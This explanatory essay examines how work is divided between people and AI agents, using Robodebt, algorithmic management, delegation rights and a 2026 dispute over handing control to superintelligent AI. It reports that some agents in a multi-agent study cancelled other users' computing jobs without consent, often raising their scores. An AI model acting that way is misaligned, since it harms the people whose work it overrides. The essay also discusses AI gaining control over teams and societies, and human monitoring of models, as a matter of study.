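Welfare recipients had to report their income every fortnight, and their payment depended on what they had earned in that fortnight. The tax office held yearly figures, which Robodebt divided by 26 and treated as the person's income in every fortnight. This calculation ignored gaps in income. Someone might earn A$26,000 between July and December, then lose the job and correctly claim benefits from January to June. Averaging gives an income of A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which the person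 earned nothing, so an honest claim looks like an overpayment.

Recipients then had to prove the calculation wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Before Robodebt, staff investigated about 20,000 such discrepancies a year and could ask employers for the missing details. At its height, Robodebt sent about 20,000 letters a week.

Much of the harm came from policy. Ministers wanted savings, and officials expected the scheme to produce more than A$1 billion. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging in this way didn't fit the law, but the proposal given to ministers indicated that no new legislation was needed. Making recipients disprove their debts was also a policy choice. A clerk with a calculator could have applied the same rule and produced the same false debts, so better AI wouldn't have made the scheme lawful.

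Automation applied the bad rule on a much larger scale, with nobody involved who might have hesitated, so it harmed hundreds of thousands of people when it might otherwise have harmed thousands. A clerk handling 20 of these files a week would probably have noticed that some people earned a lot in one half of the year and nothing in the other, and might have asked a supervisor about it. Nobody had to look at the automated cases until a recipient complained, and by then staff were dealing with complaints from all over the country.

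Robodebt is less clearly a case of crowding out. Some officials knew about the legal problem and went ahead, which looks more like a choice than a lapse of attention. None of the checks inside the government stopped the scheme in four years. It ended after a legal challenge, in which the government conceded in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was invalid. In an article from the Academy of Management, the management scholar Dirk Lindebaum called this remarkable "because normally David loses against the technical Goliath". The government later agreed to repay more than A$700 million.

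### Where the saved time goes

Treating efficiency mostly as a threat to care, as this section has so far, is unfair to people who run overstretched services, because delay also harms the people they serve. The baker waiting for an answer may lose the lease on the new shop. If a careful officer takes six weeks to give the file her full attention, she lets the baker down as surely as a careless one who refuses it in five minutes. People at the back of a queue are easy to forget because nobody has met them yet, and a target may be the office's only safeguard for them.

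Saved time can also be used for care. If the agent saves officers six minutes of paperwork on each of 1,000 files, they gain the 100 hours they would need to phone every refused applicant. Radiologists in the Swedish mammography trial did fewer readings and still found more cancers, so less human time per case doesn't have to mean worse treatment.

The hours don't necessarily go to the people the service is for. At the software company, bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, a larger increase than for other kinds of work, so some of the new capacity may well have gone into making the product work better for customers. But the developers could also have been repairing faults in new AI-written code, and the researchers couldn't tell which. Developers clearly didn't use the capacity to rest, since the share of activity outside working hours rose from 7% to 11%.

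Doctors complain that typing notes takes time away from patients, and AI systems that listen to a consultation and draft the note are meant to give that time back. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial by Lukac and colleagues, tested two of these products with 238 doctors at UCLA Health. Doctors with one product spent about 10% less time on each note than those who worked as usual. The other product made no clear difference.

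These are modest savings. If a note takes five minutes and a doctor sees 20 patients, 10% comes to ten minutes a day. The doctor could spend half a minute longer with each patient or go home ten minutes earlier, or the clinic could book a twenty-first appointment. The trial measured time spent on notes and how strained doctors felt, but not how the saved time was used. An extra appointment isn't necessarily the worst use, particularly for a patient who has waited three months for one. Doctors may also pay more attention to patients when they don't have to type, and a measure of minutes saved would miss that benefit.

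The optimistic case is therefore possible, but the technology doesn't guarantee it. A bank that wants the 100 hours spent on phone calls has to reserve them before it sets the new target, because unreserved hours will probably go to whatever work the bank measures.

### Telling crowding out from a deliberate trade-off

A fall in the number of calls doesn't by itself show that anything has been crowded out, since the manager may have decided that shorter queues mattered more than the calls. If she is surprised to hear that the calls have halved, she made no such decision. If she did make it, she should be able to say what the bank gave up, roughly how much, what it got in return and what would change her mind. Ideally she wrote this down beforehand, because almost anyone can invent a trade-off after the fact.

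The software company seems to have reduced human review partly by choice and partly without deciding to. Towards the end of the study, it deliberately began sending changes through automated review and approval, a decision about where people's attention was worthwhile. But human review had already been declining for months, and no one could have detected this from the metric the company had chosen to track.

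To learn more about why the calls became rare, the bank could remove the target for some officers, chosen at random, and shorten the queue for others. It could then check whether calls become more common in either group.

| Why calls became rare | Bank removes the target but keeps the long queue | Bank shortens the queue but keeps the target |
|---|---|---|
| Officers earned credit only for closed files | Calls recover | Calls stay rare while there are files left to close |
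| Officers had no time | Calls stay rare | Calls recover |
| Officers had come to care less about them | Calls stay rare | Calls stay rare |

The results would be messier than the table because more than one cause can operate at once. The last row is also hard to establish. Lateness in Haifa stayed high after the fine ended, but that didn't prove the parents had lost their sense of obligation. Officers who don't go back to phoning applicants may care less, or they may just have learned that nobody minds. The bank could help separate these explanations by asking officers, before and after the target, to judge how badly refused applicants were treated in cases from another bank, where the officers' own workload doesn't matter. If they become more forgiving of silence than colleagues who never had the target, their standards have probably changed.

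A manager who passes all these tests could still be wrong. She may have known exactly how many calls the bank would lose and decided that refused applicants could do without them. The baker would then object to her decision rather than to any inattention, and might reasonably ask why the manager got to make it.

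## Who decides how the work is divided

The manager could make that decision because the bank gave her the right to set the team's allocation. Whoever holds this right decides which files the agent settles alone, how many the officers read and who may change the arrangement later. Someone can also hold it without being chosen. For example, if the manager keeps the vendor's default settings because she is busy, the vendor has set part of the allocation.

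### Five claims to the right

The bank has the most obvious claim to decide how the work is divided. It owns the business, loses money on bad loans and is accountable to the regulator. It can also see how all 1,000 files turn out, while each officer sees only her own queue. But other people bear most of the harm from mistakes such as wrongly refusing the baker, who may lose a shop when the bank loses some interest.

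Officers know things about the work that no list of tasks includes, such as how often a call about a missing invoice reveals something more important. They may also be blamed when the arrangement fails, and it seems unfair to hold people responsible for work whose conditions they had no part in setting. But officers also have their own interests, and might keep the standard files to protect their jobs, even though in the earlier example this would mean 27 more wrong decisions per thousand.

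The vendor can see its model fail at many banks, so it may recognise a dangerous use before any one customer does. That is a good reason to let the vendor forbid some uses, but not to let it decide how much of the work to automate, because it probably earns more when banks use the model more.

Applicants have the most at stake in their own files, so the bank could let each of them choose between a quick decision by the agent and a slower one by an officer, provided it told them how often each is wrong. But one applicant's choice affects the others. If 500 people chose an officer, the 100 with unusual files, who benefit most from an officer's review, would wait much longer. Nobody would let applicants decide how strictly the bank tests their ability to repay.

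The public can use the law to act for people who aren't there to argue, such as next year's applicants. A law also stops a careful bank from losing business to a careless one. But a legislature can't know which of this bank's files are unusual, and it may take years to correct a bad rule.

None of these claims is strong enough to justify giving one party the whole right to decide, and the parties can share it. The law can set minimum duties, the vendor can rule out uses it knows to be unsafe, and applicants can choose whom they talk to. The manager would still settle most of the rest, but she should have to explain her decisions to officers and applicants and give them a way to get a bad arrangement changed.

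### What people want

A manager might try to settle how the work is divided by asking people what they prefer. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) covered 844 tasks in 104 US occupations. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half of the tasks, they wanted more human agency than experts considered technically necessary.

The workers may still have been right about the technology, since an officer can accept that an agent could assess a bakery without her and yet want to do it herself. The gap between what workers want and what experts think necessary may well grow as AI systems improve.

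Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, looked beyond paid work. They asked 289 US adults who had used AI about 45 possible uses of an AI agent, in nine areas of life. Each person considered one use from each area and said how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. The average answer, from 0 (none) to 4 (all), was 2.40 for travel, 2.07 for personal finance, 1.96 for work and 1.51 for mental health. Only 15% of answers favoured handing over the entire task, and 16% favoured handing over none of it.

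People who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted less of it, but the effect was small. With other factors held constant, people who were extremely worried scored about 0.3 points lower than those who weren't worried at all. The difference between people who completely trusted the agent and those who didn't trust it at all was about 1.9 points.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which AI carries out much of a task while people keep authority over important decisions. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The written answers support this conclusion less strongly than the paper suggests, because they show that some people want to keep final authority but not that most would insist on it. In 48% of the 2,156 usable answers,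 participants asked the AI to carry out the task or take an action, but in only 8.8% did they explicitly keep a right to review, approve or decide. Others may have taken their own final say for granted, because the question was about how the AI should do the task.

The participants were also unusually comfortable with AI (62% had a positive attitude towards it), and they judged imaginary agents. An applicant who has just been refused a loan might answer differently.

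Even perfect surveys wouldn't settle how the bank should divide the work. In both studies, people mainly answered questions about tasks they might do themselves, whereas the lending team's decisions affect somebody else. The manager can learn little about what the baker needs from officers' enthusiasm for a partnership with the agent. People also adjust their wishes to what they think they can get, so applicants who have only received form letters may not think of asking for a call. And even if 90% of applicants are happy with an automated refusal, the bank still has whatever obligations it had to the other 10%.

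Officers' preferences still matter, because they know best which parts of their work they find fulfilling. If two arrangements serve applicants equally well, the bank has no good reason to choose the one its officers would hate.

### When software assigns the work

The agent already decides some of what the officers do by choosing which files reach their queues. An officer has the final say on the baker's loan only if the agent sends it to her. Researchers call it algorithmic management when software assigns, times and rates people's work.

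Ride-hailing is the best-known case. Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark reported in 2016 that Uber drivers in the United States had only seconds to accept a trip and couldn't see the passenger's destination first. Drivers who turned down too many trips, or whose ratings fell too low, could lose access to the app. Uber described them as independent but had a good deal of control over how they worked.

Drivers did control *when* they worked, and many valued this highly. In 2019, the economist Keith Chen and colleagues estimated that drivers benefited more than twice as much from Uber's flexible hours as they would have from a less flexible arrangement. Chen had previously worked for Uber, but the finding is plausible. An officer whose agent let her choose her own hours might tolerate less choice of files.

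Warehouse workers often have a strict quota without that flexibility. In 2019, The Verge published a letter in which a lawyer for Amazon stated that one Baltimore warehouse had dismissed about 300 full-time workers for low productivity in a little over a year. The company's system tracked each worker's rate and generated warnings and dismissals automatically, although Amazon said supervisors could override it. A foreman with a stopwatch could have enforced the same quota, so software isn't responsible for all of the harm. But software can measure every minute of every shift, and a worker who has slowed down because of a bad back may have nobody to explain this to. The crew member told Lee and colleagues about a similar loss of contact with managers.

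Courts and legislators have begun to respond. In 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam held that Uber's dismissals of some drivers counted as automated decisions, because human involvement was little more than symbolic. Since 2022, California has required large warehouses to tell workers their quotas and has banned quotas that leave no time for breaks or using the toilet.

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further. It covers companies that organise people's work through a digital platform, such as ride-hailing and food delivery firms. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. A person must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation of important decisions and have them reviewed. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations. They must also assess the effects of their automated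 systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part.

The directive sensibly addresses one weakness of human oversight by requiring that the people who oversee these systems have the competence and authority to override them, and by forbidding the platform to punish them for doing so. It still allows software to assign the daily work, and it gives workers' representatives a right to be informed and consulted, but no veto. It also does not cover the loan officers, because they are ordinary employees of a bank. They would have to rely on other law, such as the EU's AI Act, which classes some systems for assigning tasks and monitoring performance at work as high-risk.

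### Whose agent it is

So far only the bank has had an agent, but the baker could have one too. It might log in to the baker's accounts, compare lenders and fill in the application. The bank would then have to decide whether to give it access.

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should control this choice. If the bank does, it can keep out agents that leak private data or make fraud harder to detect. But it can also shut out a good agent after the baker and the agent's developer have put work into it, perhaps because the agent keeps finding cheaper loans elsewhere. Economists call this hold-up, and people who expect it will invest less. If the baker controls the choice, hold-up is less likely, but the developer may spend too little on preventing harm to the bank and its other customers.

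Zhang and Xu favour certification. The bank would have to admit any agent that met certain standards, and could refuse the rest. The standards would include that the user authorised the agent and can withdraw that permission, and that others can audit what it does. Zhang and Xu base their support on an economic model with illustrative numbers, so it doesn't show how large the benefits would be. Certification also gives a lot of power to whoever writes the standards. A large bank that helped to write them could make them too expensive for small developers to meet.

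Even if every applicant had a certified agent, the agents might interfere with each other. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared groups in which each user had their own agent with groups in which one agent served everyone. They tested up to five AI models in four simulated settings where users had to share a scarce resource. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could message each other.

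| What users shared | Measure of success | Separate agents | One agent for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget for research jobs | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| A queue for adding code before a release | Value of code added, as a share of the best feasible plan | 81% | 92% |
| A clinic's full calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |
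| A group food order or trip booking | How often the result respected one user's particular request | about half as often | about twice as often |

The causes varied by task. In the computing task, fewer agents acted as groups grew. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted in groups of four, but only 10% did in groups of sixteen. In the booking task, a user's request almost always went to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often placed the order before receiving the request.

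GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or cut back other users' computing jobs without consent, on average between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, and runs in which they did this usually scored higher. If the baker's agent lost its place in a queue this way, the group's score might improve, but the baker would still have good reason to complain.

Separate agents don't always do worse than a single agent. When patients gave the clinic all their information at once, separate agents running GPT-5.6-terra did about as well as a single one (89.6% against 89.9%). Clearer instructions raised the score of Opus 5's separate agents at the clinic from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the single agent's. In the computing task, adding an agent to lead the group and rank jobs by value also raised the scores of groups of four and eight above the single agent's.

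The test results support having someone coordinate access to the officers' time, with a duty to be fair to all applicants. But the single agent in these tests saw every user's request and had no employer with interests of its own. The lending agent works for the bank, so the results don't show that it should also represent the baker. The baker could still want a separate agent to compare lenders and check the bank's offer.

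### The dispute over superintelligent AI

All five claims come from people or their institutions. In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 25 November, reports that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to AI systems. It cites unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. According to Mills, these employees extend the case for self-driving cars, arguing that once AI is demonstrably better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control would be irrational or even unethical. This applies the performance view to a whole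 society. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often argued for human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

Mills quoted two rival executives, both of whom had spoken before her article appeared and neither of whom had named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Giella (2026) reports in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI a thousand times more capable than they are. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said earlier that month, "I want people to have the agency over the future." He said even a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch" if people had to give up all control and voice in return.

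Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, which might make decisions faster, though that wouldn't justify giving up self-government. Axios stood by its article.

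Amodei mainly argued that governing a society is different from completing a task. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). He thinks such automation could save many lives but may need limits where it threatens jobs or where AI builds the next generation of AI. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without making their products any different. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him about the slogans.

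Some of Amodei's earlier remarks are harder to reconcile with his distinction. In February, he said that people would want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". That fits the distinction if he meant tasks such as driving, and Mills notes he has also said people should stay in charge in many cases even if they decide worse. But in 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research and "be ordering humans or other AI systems around". He may not have been recommending this, but assigning people's work, as ride-hailing apps do, is much closer to governing them than driving a car is. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) observes that his reply didn't address his past remarks.

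In the lending team, an agent that decides a standard file is completing a task. If it also decides which files it may settle and how much the baker's lease matters, it holds the right to set the allocation and is governing the team. Giving it that right is much riskier than handing it a class of files, for the reasons Herrmann and colleagues give. But the distinction can become unclear, because an agent could come to govern through tasks alone. If it decided nearly every business loan in a town, its treatment of gaps in income would in effect be the town's lending policy. The bank can prevent this only if someone is able and willing to take the files back.

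Some people in the industry may think there is no choice to make. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes a "silent consensus" that AI will take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He told an audience at Harvard that people share this view because they think the change is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball urged the audience to reject the consensus. Such a belief can help bring about the outcome it predicts, since people who expect to lose control have little reason to build ways to keep it.

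On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more concrete proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do.

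The statement says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the statement doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Until someone settles those questions, the companies the limits are meant to restrain will keep deciding for themselves.
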